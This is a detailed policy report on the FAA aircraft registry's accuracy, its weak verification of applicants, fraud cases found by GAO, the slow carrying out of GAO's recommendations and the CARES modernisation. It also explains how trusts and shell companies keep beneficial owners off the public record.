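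The number of wrong entries at any moment grows in proportion to the renewal period. If owners failed to report 2,000 sales a year (an illustrative figure), about 3,000 sales would be missing from the registry at any time under three-year renewal and about 7,000 under seven-year renewal.

Individual cases can be much worse than the average. The farmer's certificate runs from June 2026 to 30 June 2033. If he sells to his neighbour at the end of June 2028, the sale can stay hidden until the certificate expires five years later. Under the old rule, his certificate would have expired one year after the sale.

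The result depends on three assumptions:

- Sales are spread evenly over the renewal period. This is roughly plausible for honest owners, who do not plan their sales around an FAA deadline.
- Nothing exposes the sale before renewal. This is too pessimistic, because the neighbour may apply late, or he may want a loan and find that the bank insists on proper papers.
- Renewal always exposes the sale. This is too optimistic even for honest owners, since the farmer might renew by mistake. If he ignores the reminder, the certificate expires and the FAA learns that nobody has confirmed the entry, but it still does not know the neighbour's name. Under the 2010 procedure, the entry would also stay in place for about three more months before cancellation.

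Between three and seven years, the error rate the FAA forecasts rises by a factor of 3.8, while the average delay calculated here rises by a factor of only 2.3. The FAA counted deaths, moves and scrapped aircraft as well as sales, and owners may also become harder to trace the longer they go without a reminder.

Dishonest owners break the first and third assumptions. If the farmer and his neighbour both want the farmer's name to stay in the register, the farmer can renew, pay his $5 and state that nothing has changed. One false renewal adds a full period to the delay, raising the average to 4.5 years under the old rule and 10.5 under the new one, and he can repeat it at the next renewal. They can also time the sale for just after a renewal, so that the farmer has nothing to sign for almost seven years. A shorter period would force him to lie more often, but it would not expose the lie unless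 someone checked his answer.

### What GAO found when it tested the addresses

GAO tested the registry's addresses using data from 2018, eight years after the clean-up began, when owners still had to renew every three years. It used the address listed for each registrant, unless that was a post office box or a rented box in a shop and the FAA had the owner's physical address in a separate internal file. In those cases, it used the physical address. It then checked the addresses against the Postal Service's address-matching system as it stood in June 2019.

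GAO found that about 25,000 registrants' addresses, or 9 percent, did not match a valid postal address. Just over 300 aircraft dealers' addresses, or about 3 percent, also did not match. More than 2,000 registrations, about 1 percent, listed a mail drop and no physical address. The FAA requires a physical address so it can find owners for security or safety reasons.

A failed match does not prove that the owner lied or made a mistake. FAA staff type in the addresses by hand and can override the prompts from the software that checks their format, so some of the errors are the agency's own. An outdated address can also pass the check. If an owner sold her house and moved to another state, her old address would still match, because the Postal Service's system shows that a house exists, not who lives there. The 9 percent therefore does not measure the share of entries that are out of date, which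 could be higher or lower.

GAO looked more closely at seven registrations and found that the causes varied. Three owners had given no physical address. One of them had listed a UPS Store, which GAO investigators confirmed by visiting it, and the other two had listed registered agents, firms that accept legal papers on behalf of companies. Two more owners had supplied a physical address, but it was missing from the FAA's file of physical addresses. A sixth had sent in a change of address that was not yet in the data when GAO received them. The seventh was a company whose registrations the FAA had revoked decades earlier. Seven cases are too few to show how common each cause is, but at least three of the owners seem to have sent the FAA what it needed.

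GAO also checked five dealers. Three had given physical addresses as required. GAO could not confirm whether the other two were at the addresses on their forms.

GAO used a different test for registered agents because the data do not identify them. It removed commercial airlines, looked for addresses shared by several companies, and investigated a random sample of those addresses. It found at least 4,080 cases in which an agent's address was listed as the owner's physical address, although the FAA accepts an agent's address only for mail.

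This total seems to come from three agents. One agent's address appeared on about 760 registrations by some 280 differently named businesses, another's on more than 100 registrations, and the third's on more than 3,220, which add up to 4,080. The number across all agents is probably higher. GAO did not ask two of the three firms whether they had consented to this use of their addresses.

An agent's address is usually an office where staff open the mail, so it would pass the postal test. It can still be useless for finding the owner, because the agent may be unable to reach the client or may refuse the letter.

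### Entries that outlasted contact with the owner

In GAO's seventh case, the FAA revoked the registrations of a company's five aircraft in 1971 but did not remove the aircraft from the register until 2019. The FAA sent letters about the removal to the company's original address, and the Postal Service returned them as undeliverable.

The FAA's old practice of keeping revoked entries to protect their N-numbers could explain why the five aircraft stayed on the list for the first four decades. It is less clear why they remained after the re-registration of 2010 to 2013. One possible reason is that the new rule set out when to cancel an N-number after a missed re-registration, an expired certificate or a sale, but did not list revocation separately. Certificates that had ended in 1971 may also never have come up for expiry. Whatever the reason, the FAA left the aircraft on the list after deciding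 that their registrations were invalid.

In the other case, the FAA knew roughly where the aircraft was and who was flying it. Authorities in Panama seized a US-registered aircraft in 2010 over allegations that it had carried drugs to Colombia. According to an FAA official whom GAO interviewed, a Panamanian court assigned the aircraft to the country's civil aviation authority, which registered it in Panama and painted a Panamanian number on it. But the aircraft was still on the US register, so the new registration was probably invalid under the Chicago Convention. When an FAA official pointed this out, the Panamanians replaced their number with the old N-number.

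The N-number again matched the register, but the owner's entry named a US citizen at a registered agent's address and did not show that a foreign government had the aircraft. The FAA sent several letters to that address, first about removing the aircraft from the register and later about its registration expiring soon, but the agent refused them all. The Panamanian authority flew the aircraft for about a year, reportedly on radar maintenance missions, until it crashed off the coast of Panama in 2011, killing six people. At the time of the crash, the aircraft was still on the US register under the owner's name.

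## What the FAA checks and what it takes on trust

Most of the errors described in the last section were once-true entries that nobody updated, but an entry can also be wrong from the start because the applicant lied. In its 2020 audit, GAO found that FAA examiners check whether an application is complete and consistent, but generally take the applicant's word on identity, eligibility and ownership. FAA officials told the auditors that they accept names and addresses as accurate and do not try to detect deliberate fraud at this stage.

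### What an examiner looks at

An FAA examiner checks the farmer's forms for the Cessna, the chain of ownership, and that the farmer has certified that he is a US citizen. The farmer does not have to prove his citizenship, and partnerships and government bodies do not have to send extra documents either. If the FAA finds a fault, it generally lets the applicant correct the papers and resubmit them.

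The FAA checks companies more closely, though unevenly. An LLC has to send documents showing that it is organised under US or state law. The FAA generally does not ask an ordinary corporation for its certificate of incorporation, although the certificate would settle one part of the citizenship test. Registry staff can refer complicated cases, such as an LLC owned by other LLCs, to the FAA's lawyers, who may also review trust agreements and the documents of noncitizen corporations. The lawyers occasionally contact a state office to confirm that a company exists. This appears to be one of the few steps in the review that compares an applicant's documents with an outside record.

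| What the FAA needs to know | What the applicant supplied in 2020 | What the FAA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who the applicant is | Name, address and signature | Looked for gaps and inconsistencies |
| Whether he is a US citizen | A signed statement | Checked for the signature |
| Whether a corporation is American | A signed statement | Generally did not ask for incorporation papers |
| Whether he owns the aircraft | Usually a bill of sale | Compared it with earlier bills of sale |
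| Whether a dealer really trades in aircraft | A dealer application | Did not verify it |

The FAA did not collect a date of birth or driver's licence number from individuals, or a taxpayer number or state of incorporation from companies. Examiners therefore had no reliable way to distinguish people with the same name. Agents in the FAA's Law Enforcement Assistance Program, who help police forces with aircraft cases, told GAO that they struggle daily to identify people with common or hyphenated names. The FAA held some personal details about pilots, whom it licenses, but did not use them to check aircraft applications. Congress told the agency in 1988 to collect driver's licence and taxpayer numbers from owners, but the agency dropped the plan in 2005, partly because the aircraft records are public.

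The main safeguard is the applicant's signature. Anyone who signs a false application risks prosecution and the loss of the registration, and in 2018 the FAA added the specific penalties to the signature block. This warning probably makes honest applicants more careful, and it helps prosecutors show that a false statement was deliberate, but it is unlikely to deter someone who signs in another person's name.

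A false statement can also survive renewal. When an owner certifies that nothing has changed, the FAA does not review his eligibility again.

Dealers faced even less scrutiny. GAO found that the FAA did not verify a dealer's identity, look for past violations or confirm that the dealer was substantially engaged in making or selling aircraft. Law Enforcement Assistance agents said some dealers had acted as nominees, using their certificates to register aircraft for foreign buyers. Because one certificate covers every aircraft the dealer owns, a false application for a dealer's certificate can do more damage than a false application for an ordinary registration.

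### Why the FAA does not verify

One reason FAA officials gave GAO for not verifying applications is that the law directs the agency to register aircraft that meet the eligibility requirements, but does not require it to check what applicants write. The officials also said that they have the authority to collect information for verification, so the agency has chosen not to make checks that the law permits. Without them, the FAA cannot be sure that it is registering only eligible aircraft, as the law requires.

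The practical reason was a lack of tools and money. The registry's computer system had its last significant upgrade in 2008. By 2019 it had intermittent outages and ran on an outdated programming language, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Officials hoped a new system would let them compare applications with other government databases.

The government is partly responsible for the money problem because it has kept the registration fee at $5 since 1964. GAO calculated that the fee would have been $41 in 2019 if it had kept up with inflation. The roughly 71,000 applications the FAA received in 2018 would bring in about $355,000 at $5 each and about $2.9 million at $41. In 1993, GAO estimated that the agency had given up $6.5 million since 1968 by charging less than it cost to process an application, a difference that taxpayers cover.

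Congress lets the FAA set a registration fee up to the estimated cost of the work and adjust it when that cost changes. The agency has long known that $5 is too little. When it proposed re-registration, AOPA warned that owners might have to pay $130 every three years, according to AVweb's *AOPA: FAA Aircraft "Re-Registration" Equals User Fee?* AOPA saw this as a hidden user fee and questioned how the FAA would calculate the cost of updating a registry that had been allowed to deteriorate. The objection has some merit, since careful owners would be paying to correct other people's records. But $130 is little compared with the price of almost any aircraft, and the 2010 rule kept the fee at $5.

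The FAA has been working on raising the $5 fee since 2013. By February 2024 it had a model of what the registry's services cost, and that August it planned to publish an advance notice, in which an agency asks for comments before proposing a rule. GAO's page on the audit shows that the FAA was still considering the fee rule internally in December 2025. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists no proposal on registry fees between early July and mid-September 2026. The $5 fee therefore appears to have lasted 62 years.

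GAO argued that preventing fraud usually costs less than pursuing it afterwards. It did not estimate how many false applications the FAA receives or what it would cost to check them all, so the audit cannot show that full verification would pay for itself. GAO also accepted that self-certification may be appropriate for the law-abiding majority. It proposed assessing the risks first and then checking some applicants more closely than others.

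### Four cases that got through

GAO started with more than 1,200 publications and reports and selected cases that illustrate weaknesses. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how common fraud is, but they do show that different kinds of lies require different checks.

In a 2017 case, someone registered an aircraft to an LLC and named two members. One name belonged to a real man whose identity the applicant had stolen. The other was "John Doe", the name American courts use for a person they cannot identify. The FAA accepted both, and the registration stood for about a year. FAA and Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agents discovered the fraud while investigating aircraft flying outside the United States. When they contacted the real man, he said he had never belonged to the LLC, owned an aircraft or signed any registration papers.

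A check against driver's licence records might have missed the stolen identity if the thief also had the victim's licence number. The check should have flagged John Doe, and so should any examiner who read the form with suspicion. A letter to the victim would have exposed the fraud, as long as the FAA didn't take his address from the application.

The second lie was about ownership. In 2010 and 2011 an aircraft broker sent the FAA registration applications and forged bills of sale for 22 aircraft that neither he nor his company owned. The FAA issued certificates, which he used to support a loan application. A bank lent him about $3 million, and he put it into his failing sales business. The bank did not discover the fraud until more than a year after he first gave it the papers. He pleaded guilty in 2013 to bank fraud and to making false statements to the bank and the FAA, and the court ordered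 him to repay about $2.4 million.

The real owners told investigators that they had never sold or parted with their aircraft. One could not fly for two years because the registration was in the broker's name, and another spent thousands of dollars in legal fees to get his registration back. The broker, a licensed dealer, renewed his dealer certificate during the fraud.

An identity check would not have helped, because the broker used his own name and his own company. The forgeries also showed the unbroken chain of ownership the examiner was looking for. But at least some of the victims must have been on the register when the forged papers arrived, so the FAA could have written to them before approving the change. A letter would have cost very little and worked wherever the address was still current. GAO did not recommend such a notice. The bank could also have protected itself. The certificate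 is not evidence of ownership, and a physical inspection would have shown that somebody else had the aircraft.

In the third case, a US corporation acted as a nominee for entities with known ties to the Sinaloa Cartel, a Mexican drug trafficking organisation. It bought an aircraft and registered it as its own in 2014. The entities could not have registered the aircraft themselves because their owners were not US citizens. Law enforcement officers already knew about the scheme and seized the aircraft shortly after the buyers made the final payment. The government took ownership of it in 2016.

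This is the hardest of the four to catch from the papers. The corporation existed and had bought the aircraft, so a check of its identity or the bill of sale would probably have found nothing wrong. But it falsely claimed to be the true owner. To test that claim, an examiner would have had to ask where the money came from and who would control the aircraft. A search of police records might have been enough here, since officers had previously investigated the corporation over false registrations for a criminal organisation, but it would not have caught a nominee with no record.

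The fourth case began in 2017, when the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, named Venezuela's executive vice president as a major drug trafficker. It also sanctioned a front man who had laundered money and bought assets for him. One of the front man's five US companies, an LLC, had a US-registered aircraft. OFAC blocked the LLC and the aircraft and told the FAA, which put a warning flag on the aircraft's record.

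The FAA then gave the same LLC a dealer certificate. The flags on aircraft records did not cover dealer records, so no flag appeared when the LLC applied, and it held the certificate for a year until it expired. The certificate could have allowed the LLC to fly an aircraft it was not supposed to use. In 2019 the FAA took the blocked aircraft off the register, but it did so because the renewal papers contained numerous errors.

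### Why later searches missed what the FAA already had

Even when an applicant truthfully named the people behind a trust or company, the FAA had difficulty using the names. It could search basic facts from the application form, but it kept most of the other names, including those of stockholders, directors, managers and the parties to trusts, as scanned images in PDF files. GAO found an aircraft registered to a company whose only stockholder was under US sanctions. The stockholder's name was in the FAA's files, but the agency had no way to search all registrations for it.

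The FAA kept applications and bills of sale in one system and papers such as trust agreements in another. Staff could open files in the second system only one record at a time, and could not trace an N-number across records or link these files to the searchable data. Most investigators could not open them remotely, because they were available only in Oklahoma City.

No common identifier linked a person's different roles either. Suppose the surgeon from the earlier example owned shares in a company that had one aircraft, managed a company that had another, and set up a trust that held a third. If the aircraft were registered to the companies and the trustee, an investigator who searched for the surgeon's name would find none of them. The investigator would have to suspect a connection first, then request the right files and read them.

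The FAA also did not routinely compare its records with the government's sanctions list, which anyone can download from OFAC's website. Instead, it waited for OFAC to contact it. OFAC's staff searched the public register, where a shell company or voting trust could hide the person they were looking for. FAA officials said that checking the list themselves would take resources and slow registrations.

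A match would not have let the FAA refuse the application. Officials told GAO that they have no authority to deny or revoke a registration only because the owner is under sanctions. When OFAC blocks an aircraft, the owner keeps the title but loses the normal rights to use it, so a blocked aircraft can still have a valid registration. An early warning is still useful because the FAA can delay the paperwork while it consults OFAC, which gives investigators time to find the aircraft.

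The FAA processes registrations faster for owners who declare a plan to fly abroad. In 2020 these owners waited a day at most, compared with the usual 16 to 20 working days. DEA officials complained that this left them little time to find out who owned an aircraft or where the money had come from. Homeland Security Investigations, the agency that investigates cross-border crime, was not receiving the declarations. Its officials said that in one case they might have seized an aircraft two years earlier if they had seen the declaration when the owner registered.

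Registry officials told GAO that their role was mainly to record information and that other parts of the FAA were responsible for detecting fraud. One Law Enforcement Assistance agent checked each day's new filings against other sources for signs of fraud, and in 2018 the agents and the registry began to flag applications from people they suspected of abusing the system. But these efforts depended on individual agents noticing something, and the agents could search only the data that the registry had made searchable.

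### What GAO found by matching data

To show what the FAA could do with its records, GAO tested them for five indicators of risk. It used registry data from 2010 to 2018, the sanctions list as of March 2019, and outside information on accidents and high-risk countries. The table gives GAO's main published counts and some harmless reasons an aircraft might have each indicator. The groups counted overlap and some are partial, so the counts do not add up to GAO's total.

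| Indicator | Main count published | Possible harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| A registered agent's address as the owner's physical address | At least 4,080 | A small company has no office of its own |
| Opaque ownership, such as noncitizen trusts and companies using voting trusts | About 6,800 of those two kinds | Foreign investors want to own an aircraft lawfully |
| An address in a country linked to drug production or money laundering | 251 that also used one of those two structures and were on the money laundering list | The owner lives or does business there |
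| A sanctioned owner | 6 aircraft | Few, once somebody has confirmed the identity |
| An accident or incident outside the United States | 303 | The aircraft was on an ordinary trip |

More than 17,000 registrations, nearly 6 percent of the register, had at least one indicator. Over 15,000 had only one, about 2,000 had two, and 140 had three or more. GAO stressed that the indicators "do not prove fraud" or any other unlawful activity, and offered them as starting points for inquiry. GAO also reviewed 20 of these registrations, chosen at random. The indicators were generally correct, but GAO found no further signs of risk apart from the sanctions cases it already knew about.

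The six aircraft with sanctioned owners were all connected to Venezuela. Each had an intermediary, someone who registers aircraft for clients, and each used either a noncitizen trust or a company with a voting trust. Five of the six had received the faster processing for flights abroad. OFAC had already told the FAA about four of them. Of the other two, OFAC was taking separate action on one, and the owner had reported the other as destroyed or scrapped four years before the sanctions. GAO therefore found little that OFAC did not know. It also found the six partly by researching particular cases and intermediaries, because many of the relevant names were in the PDF files. The cases are better evidence that sanctioned people used these structures than that matching would have caught them sooner.

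The exercise is more persuasive as a way to decide where to look first. If each registration took four hours to investigate (an illustrative figure), one investigator would need about 38 working years for all 17,000, but only about 14 weeks for the 140 with three or more indicators. Counting indicators is a crude way to rank registrations, though, because a confirmed match with the sanctions list matters much more than an accident abroad. The nominee in the Sinaloa case could also have had no indicators at all.

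### The fifteen recommendations

GAO made 15 recommendations in March 2020, and the FAA agreed with all of them. *Aircraft Registrations* (Shea, 2024), a GAO director's testimony to a Senate caucus on drug control, reports that the agency had carried out three of them four years later. All three concerned planning. The FAA had assessed its fraud risks, decided how much risk it would tolerate and written a strategy.

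By May 2026 the count had risen to four, with one more partly done and ten open. GAO's page gives the following status, based on what the FAA had reported by December 2025:

| What GAO asked for (its numbering) | Status |
|---|---|
| Assess fraud risks and plan a response (1–3) | Done by March 2022 |
| Collect dates of birth and licence details from individuals, and details of anyone who owns more than 25 percent of an aircraft through a private company (4, 5) | Open, with a rule under review inside the FAA |
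| Verify applicants and dealers (6) | Open, waiting for the same rule |
| Raise fees to cover the cost (7) | Open, with a fee rule under review |
| Put the scanned records into a format that computers can analyse (8) | Done in 2024 |
| Link related people and companies through a common identifier (9) | Open, though the FAA says it has developed one |
| Check the sanctions list (10) | Open, waiting for an agreement with Homeland Security Investigations |
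| Look for patterns of fraud and act on them (11, 12) | Open, waiting for the same agreement |
| Create a way to suspend or revoke dealer certificates (13) | Open |
| Put cooperation with law enforcement on a formal basis (14) | Open, waiting for the same agreement |
| Share declarations of international flights with law enforcement (15) | Partly done |

The FAA has been slow to implement GAO's recommendations on the registry, even by the standards of its parent department, the Department of Transportation. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the transport secretary, reports that the department has implemented 70 percent of its five-year-old recommendations, compared with 77 percent across the government. The registry's figure after six years is 27 percent. In May, GAO's page still marked verification and fees as priorities, but the June letter does not mention the registry.

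The rule on owner data shows how the delay built up. In March 2021 the FAA said it could collect personal information without a new rule. Two years later it said it needed a rule for the additional data and would start the rulemaking by December 2023. In late 2024 the registry sent a proposal to the FAA's rulemaking office, which was still considering it a year later. The agreement with Homeland Security Investigations has also been delayed. The FAA first expected to finish it by the end of 2023, but its lawyers were still reviewing it in December 2025. A Homeland Security Investigations officer worked with the FAA as a liaison in 2023, but only from July to August.

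Congress passed an act in May 2024 ordering the FAA to carry out ten of the recommendations. GAO's page lists verification and the new owner data among them, but not the fee increase, so Congress seems to have ordered the checks without ordering the fee that was supposed to pay for them. The act also set a timetable for the four recommendations on identifiers, sanctions, patterns and responses, tied to the launch of the new computer system or to 1 January 2026. All four were still open in December 2025.

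Some of the completed work is more limited than its status suggests. The FAA satisfied the recommendation on data format by saving its files as searchable PDFs. This is an improvement, because an investigator can now search a trust agreement for a word. But the files are still not a database that records who the trustor and trustee are, and a text search may miss a misspelled name or an illegible signature.

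The new owner data would not have stopped every one of the four earlier frauds either. A nominee working for a cartel could leave the real owners off a form that asked for everyone who owned more than 25 percent. The lie would be easier to prosecute because the nominee would have signed a specific false statement, but the FAA would still need a reason to doubt the statement.

GAO and the FAA seem to disagree about whether existing rules let the FAA suspend or revoke a dealer certificate. GAO found in 2020 that the FAA's regulations provided no way to do so. The FAA replied in March 2024 that it already had processes for this when a dealer broke the rules. GAO left the recommendation open, and by December 2025 the FAA had accepted that it needed new procedures for prevention and inspection, as well as the rule on verification.

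### The computer system that Congress ordered

Many of these repairs depend on the Civil Aviation Registry Electronic Services, or CARES, a web-based system that will replace the registry's old software. Congress ordered the modernisation in section 546 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. Shackelford's *FAA Aircraft Registration Updates*, a law firm article, lists the required upgrades: digital records, digital processes in place of paper, electronic filing, and broader remote access. None of them requires the FAA to check whether a filing is true. That aim came later, and ESC's *Civil Aviation Registry Electronic Services (CARES) Initiative*, a notice from an FAA service centre, says the system will also help address GAO's audit.

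Congress gave the FAA three years. The expected date for completion has moved several times since then:

| When the FAA gave the date | Expected milestone |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Launch on 5 October 2021 |
| April 2024 | CARES becomes the official system of record in late 2025 |
| February 2025 | Full implementation by the end of 2025 |
| December 2025 | System of record in early 2026 |
| By May 2026 | Full operating capability in autumn 2026 |

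AIN's *FAA Electronic Civil Registry To Roll Out on October 5* (2021), a report in the aviation trade press, gives the launch date, which matches the three-year deadline. The FAA missed it and released a first version with limited functions in December 2022. AIN's *FAA Rule Takes Step toward Digital Aircraft Registration* (2025) reported hopes of finishing by the end of that year. The FAA's *Civil Aviation Registration Electronic Services (CARES)*, a privacy document, gives the latest date, about five years after the original deadline.

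According to the FAA, CARES already lets individuals, corporations and LLCs fill in and sign an application online, upload documents, request an N-number and pay. The larger change for lenders and buyers is still to come. *The Uncertain Costs of Modernizing the FAA Civil Aircraft Registry*, from NAFA, an association of aircraft lenders, describes a single legal repository for registrations and recorded documents, with real-time access to aircraft records.

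CARES has also brought in the first routine identity check. Since December 2022, individuals, corporations and LLCs that use the system have had to prove who they are through an FAA login service, and an outside company verifies the information. This check might have stopped the LLC with John Doe as a member, depending on whether it covered every member or only the person filing. But Shea told the Senate caucus that CARES permanently saved only an individual's name, physical address and statement of citizenship. An investigator who later wanted a date of birth to tell two people apart would still not find one.

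The system also blocks account creation from internet addresses in countries under US sanctions. This is a weak control, since a sanctioned owner can use an American intermediary, as the owners of all six Venezuelan aircraft did. The common identifier looks more useful. The FAA said in 2024 that it could apply one to 88 percent of its aircraft applicants, and that the remaining types of owner would follow once CARES became the system of record.

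By June 2025 the FAA was already sending declarations of international flights to Homeland Security Investigations every day, so its agents can now learn of a planned departure while the aircraft may still be in the country. They cannot yet look up the declarations in CARES themselves. The FAA told GAO that it would add this feature after CARES becomes the system of record, and that it would wait until then to provide evidence that the common identifier links people who share an interest in an aircraft.

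## How trusts and companies keep the real owner out of the record

The applicants in the last section's fraud cases lied to the FAA, but an owner can also stay out of the public register without filing anything false. If a trustee or a company holds title to the aircraft, the register correctly lists that trustee or company. GAO describes four legal ways to do this: noncitizen trusts, corporations that use voting trusts, shell companies and LLCs. Registering an aircraft through a nominee who falsely claims to be the owner is illegal.

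### How a noncitizen trust works

Suppose a hotel owner in Lisbon buys a business jet and wants an N-number for it. He is neither a US citizen nor a resident alien, so he cannot register the jet himself. A noncitizen trust solves this in five steps:

1. He signs a trust agreement and transfers title to a US trustee, often a bank or trust company, according to Corporate Jet Investor's *Non-Citizen Trusts*. He is now the trustor, and usually also the beneficiary, the person for whose benefit the trustee holds the jet.
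2. The trustee gives him the use of the jet through a lease or similar agreement, as NBAA (2018) explains.
3. The trustee applies to register the jet as its owner. Along with the usual application and bill of sale, it sends the FAA a copy of every document that legally affects the trust relationship, and an affidavit about foreign control.
4. The FAA's lawyers read the trust agreement and, if they approve it, issue an opinion that allows the registration.
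5. The FAA registers the jet to the trustee.

Anyone who looks up the N-number finds the trustee's name and address. The entry might not show that there is a trust, because the application form has no category for trusts and the FAA lists the trustee as an individual or a corporation. In June 2019 the FAA's data included 11,364 trusts of all kinds. The trust agreement should name the hotel owner if he signed it himself, but it may name only a company if he used one as the trustor.

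### The limit on control

Section 47.7 of the FAA's regulations limits how much control foreigners have over the trustee, but not how much they benefit from the aircraft. The FAA set out its reading of the rule in a policy clarification in the Federal Register (2013). For trustors and beneficiaries who are neither US citizens nor resident aliens, the limits are:

| What they may have | Limit for all of them together |
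|---|---|
| Power to influence or limit the trustee's use of its authority | 25 percent |
| Power to direct or remove the trustee | 25 percent |
| Beneficial interest in the trust | None |
| Power to end the trust | None |

The hotel owner can therefore have the whole benefit of the jet while the trustee has the title and, on paper, at least 75 percent of the control. The FAA wants the trustee to be a lasting and independent owner because it believes this protects US interests. It derives the 25 percent limit from the statute, so it cannot change the limit by regulation.

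An agreement that lets the hotel owner dismiss the trustee on his own breaks the rule. Many agreements allowed dismissal "for cause" without listing any causes, and the FAA objected that almost anything could then count as a cause. It now expects agreements to list specific causes, such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but says that agreements that do so must still keep within the 25 percent limit.

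The Aviation Working Group, which represents a wide range of aviation businesses, answered that strict compliance was impractical and that bringing US citizens into the decision "adds a layer of expense and bureaucracy". It asked the FAA not to enforce the wording strictly. The FAA refused, pointing out that some early trusts had given foreign trustors no power to remove the trustee but full power to end the trust, and suggested that the industry could do this again.

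This advice weakens the rule it was meant to save. Ending the trust would probably end the registration too, but the hotel owner could then set up a new trust with a more obliging trustee and apply again, losing some time and money. A trustee that wants to keep the owner's business knows this, so it has a reason to do what he asks.

The lease or operating agreement can also return control to the hotel owner. When the FAA reviewed some of these agreements, it found that many contradicted the trust agreement or gave the foreign party more power over the trustee. Since 2013 it has required trustees to submit them or give an assurance that none exists. But if the FAA finds an agreement acceptable and the applicant asks for it back, the FAA returns it and keeps only a short summary. An investigator may later have to ask the trustee what it and the hotel owner agreed.

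The trust also avoids the limit on where noncitizen corporations may use their aircraft. According to the FAA, Congress introduced that limit in the late 1970s to stop US registration from becoming a "flag of convenience", a shipping term for a country where owners register their ships to avoid taxes or stricter rules elsewhere. The limit does not apply to US citizens, and the trustee is one, so the jet can be based permanently in Lisbon.

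### Voting trusts

The hotel owner could instead form a corporation in Florida, appoint enough US citizens as directors and officers, and keep all the shares. The corporation would fail the citizenship test because a foreigner would control too many of its votes. He could fix this with a voting trust, which transfers the votes to a US citizen, the voting trustee, and leaves him the financial benefit of the shares. If the corporation also meets the other parts of the test, it can register the jet in its own name. The public entry then names the corporation but not the hotel owner or the voting trustee.

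The corporation has to send the FAA the voting trust agreement and an affidavit from each voting trustee. The trustee must swear that he:

- is a US citizen;
- has never been a director, officer, employee, lawyer or agent of any other party to the agreement, and does not expect to become one;
- is not a beneficiary, creditor, debtor, supplier or contractor of any other party, and does not expect to become one;
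- knows of no relationship through which another party might influence his judgement.

These conditions are strict, but an affidavit is another form of self-certification. GAO warns that the voting trustee may work for the corporation, or for the intermediary who set it up. An examiner would struggle to detect this from the papers.

In one of GAO's examples, a single lawyer set up several corporations through a registered agent service between 2011 and 2018, created voting trusts so that they would count as US citizens, and served as their director. Two of the corporations registered aircraft. In 2019 OFAC sanctioned people associated with these companies over bribes and a scheme to exploit Venezuela's currency rules. The lawyer had helped sell one of the aircraft about a month earlier, and he resigned as director of the other company when OFAC announced the sanctions. The government had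 already seized a third aircraft, which he had helped register in 2012 for a corporation with a single Venezuelan owner.

GAO notes that intermediaries in such cases used methods the registration rules allow. The front man for Venezuela's vice president, described in the last section, also used one of these methods. Shea told the Senate caucus that the front man's LLC had met the citizenship requirement through a voting trust.

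### Shell companies and layers

A shell company has little or no business of its own. Owners commonly create one just to hold title to an aircraft. An agent in the FAA's Law Enforcement Assistance Program told GAO that one sign of such a company is a name that contains an N-number.

A single company hides little if its papers identify the people behind it, as Lakeshore Air's should identify the surgeon. But if Lakeshore Air's only member were a second LLC, and a third LLC owned the second, its FAA filing could be accurate without naming any person. FAA officials call this "stacked" ownership. An investigator would have to look up the second company in the state where it was formed, and some states do not ask for members' names when an LLC is formed. The investigator may then have to continue the search abroad.

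A company also lets its owner sell an aircraft without transferring title. The surgeon could sell Lakeshore Air to a friend instead of selling the jet. The company would still be the registered owner, so there would be no bill of sale for the jet and no new registration. As long as the company remained a US citizen under the test, the entry would look correct. FAA officials told GAO that the ownership of an LLC can change at any time after registration, which makes it harder to identify the beneficial owner.

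These layers slow investigators down even when they do find the owner. Law Enforcement Assistance agents said that a company's secretary often signs the application, and that finding out whom the secretary works for takes time. One DEA official said that he never identified the beneficial owner in two of his cases.

Whether anyone in the chain knows the owner depends partly on the type of intermediary. Most intermediaries, such as lawyers and trust companies that are not banks, do not have to find out who is behind their clients, although some told GAO that they check anyway. But since May 2018, banks have had to identify every person who owns at least 25 percent of a company that opens an account, and one person who controls it.

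In 2006 a large US bank became trustee of an aircraft for a Lebanese politician. Financial regulations required the bank to learn more about him, and it discovered that an organisation on the US government's terrorism list was backing him. The bank resigned as trustee and had the registration cancelled. The check worked because the law made the bank, rather than the FAA, responsible for it.

### How many aircraft

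GAO counted the four arrangements in the registry's 2018 data. All the figures except the one for LLCs are estimates.

| Arrangement | Aircraft in 2018 | Who appears as registered owner |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | 54,549 | The LLC |
| Likely shell company | About 2,300 | The company |
| Noncitizen trust | About 3,300 | The trustee |
| Corporation using a voting trust | About 4,200 | The corporation |

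These figures overlap, so adding them would count some aircraft more than once. A shell company is often an LLC, and a corporation with a voting trust may also be a shell. The FAA also kept noncitizen trusts and voting trusts in one list, so GAO had to estimate the number of each.

The LLC figure is by far the largest but is the weakest evidence of secrecy, since many LLCs are small businesses or families with one aircraft. GAO did not treat an LLC alone as a warning sign when it tested the data.

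### Tracing one aircraft through its papers

In 2010 a bank registered an aircraft as trustee of a noncitizen trust whose beneficial owner was a wealthy foreign national. GAO later read the registration file, and the table shows what an investigator could learn from each part.

| Part of the record | What it shows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registered owner | The bank acting as trustee | Whom the bank is acting for |
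| Trustor in the trust agreement | A company established in the British Virgin Islands | Who owns the company |
| Trustor's postal address | A post office box in Switzerland | Where the company or its owner can be found |
| Trustor's email address | Apparently another trust company | Which client that company is serving |
| Signatures for the trustor | Directors of two more companies, apparently also intermediaries | The signers' names, since both signatures are illegible and neither has a printed name |

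The file showed a chain of intermediaries in several places, but GAO does not report that the beneficial owner's name appeared in it. The FAA registered the aircraft anyway, although it now rejects application forms signed in this way.

An investigator's best lead was probably the bank, which may have had more information in its files. But the bank set up the trust eight years before the 2018 rule on identifying the owners of companies. In 2019 the foreign national agreed to forfeit the aircraft and other property in exchange for the release of some frozen assets. The agreement, which Shea describes as part of a Malaysian money laundering case, was not a finding of guilt or liability.

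GAO's second example involved no known wrongdoing, but the trustee was harder to trace. GAO changed the names. An intermediary used a company formation service to set up N003 Inc., apparently a shell, shortly before applying for registration. He made himself its director and gave the registered agent's mailing address as the owner's. N003 Inc. became the trustee for a foreign corporation, DEF Ltd., whose owner GAO could not identify. The FAA could write only to a registered agent, who might not forward the letter to the intermediary, whereas in the first case it could write to a bank with staff and a reputation.

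### Why owners use these structures

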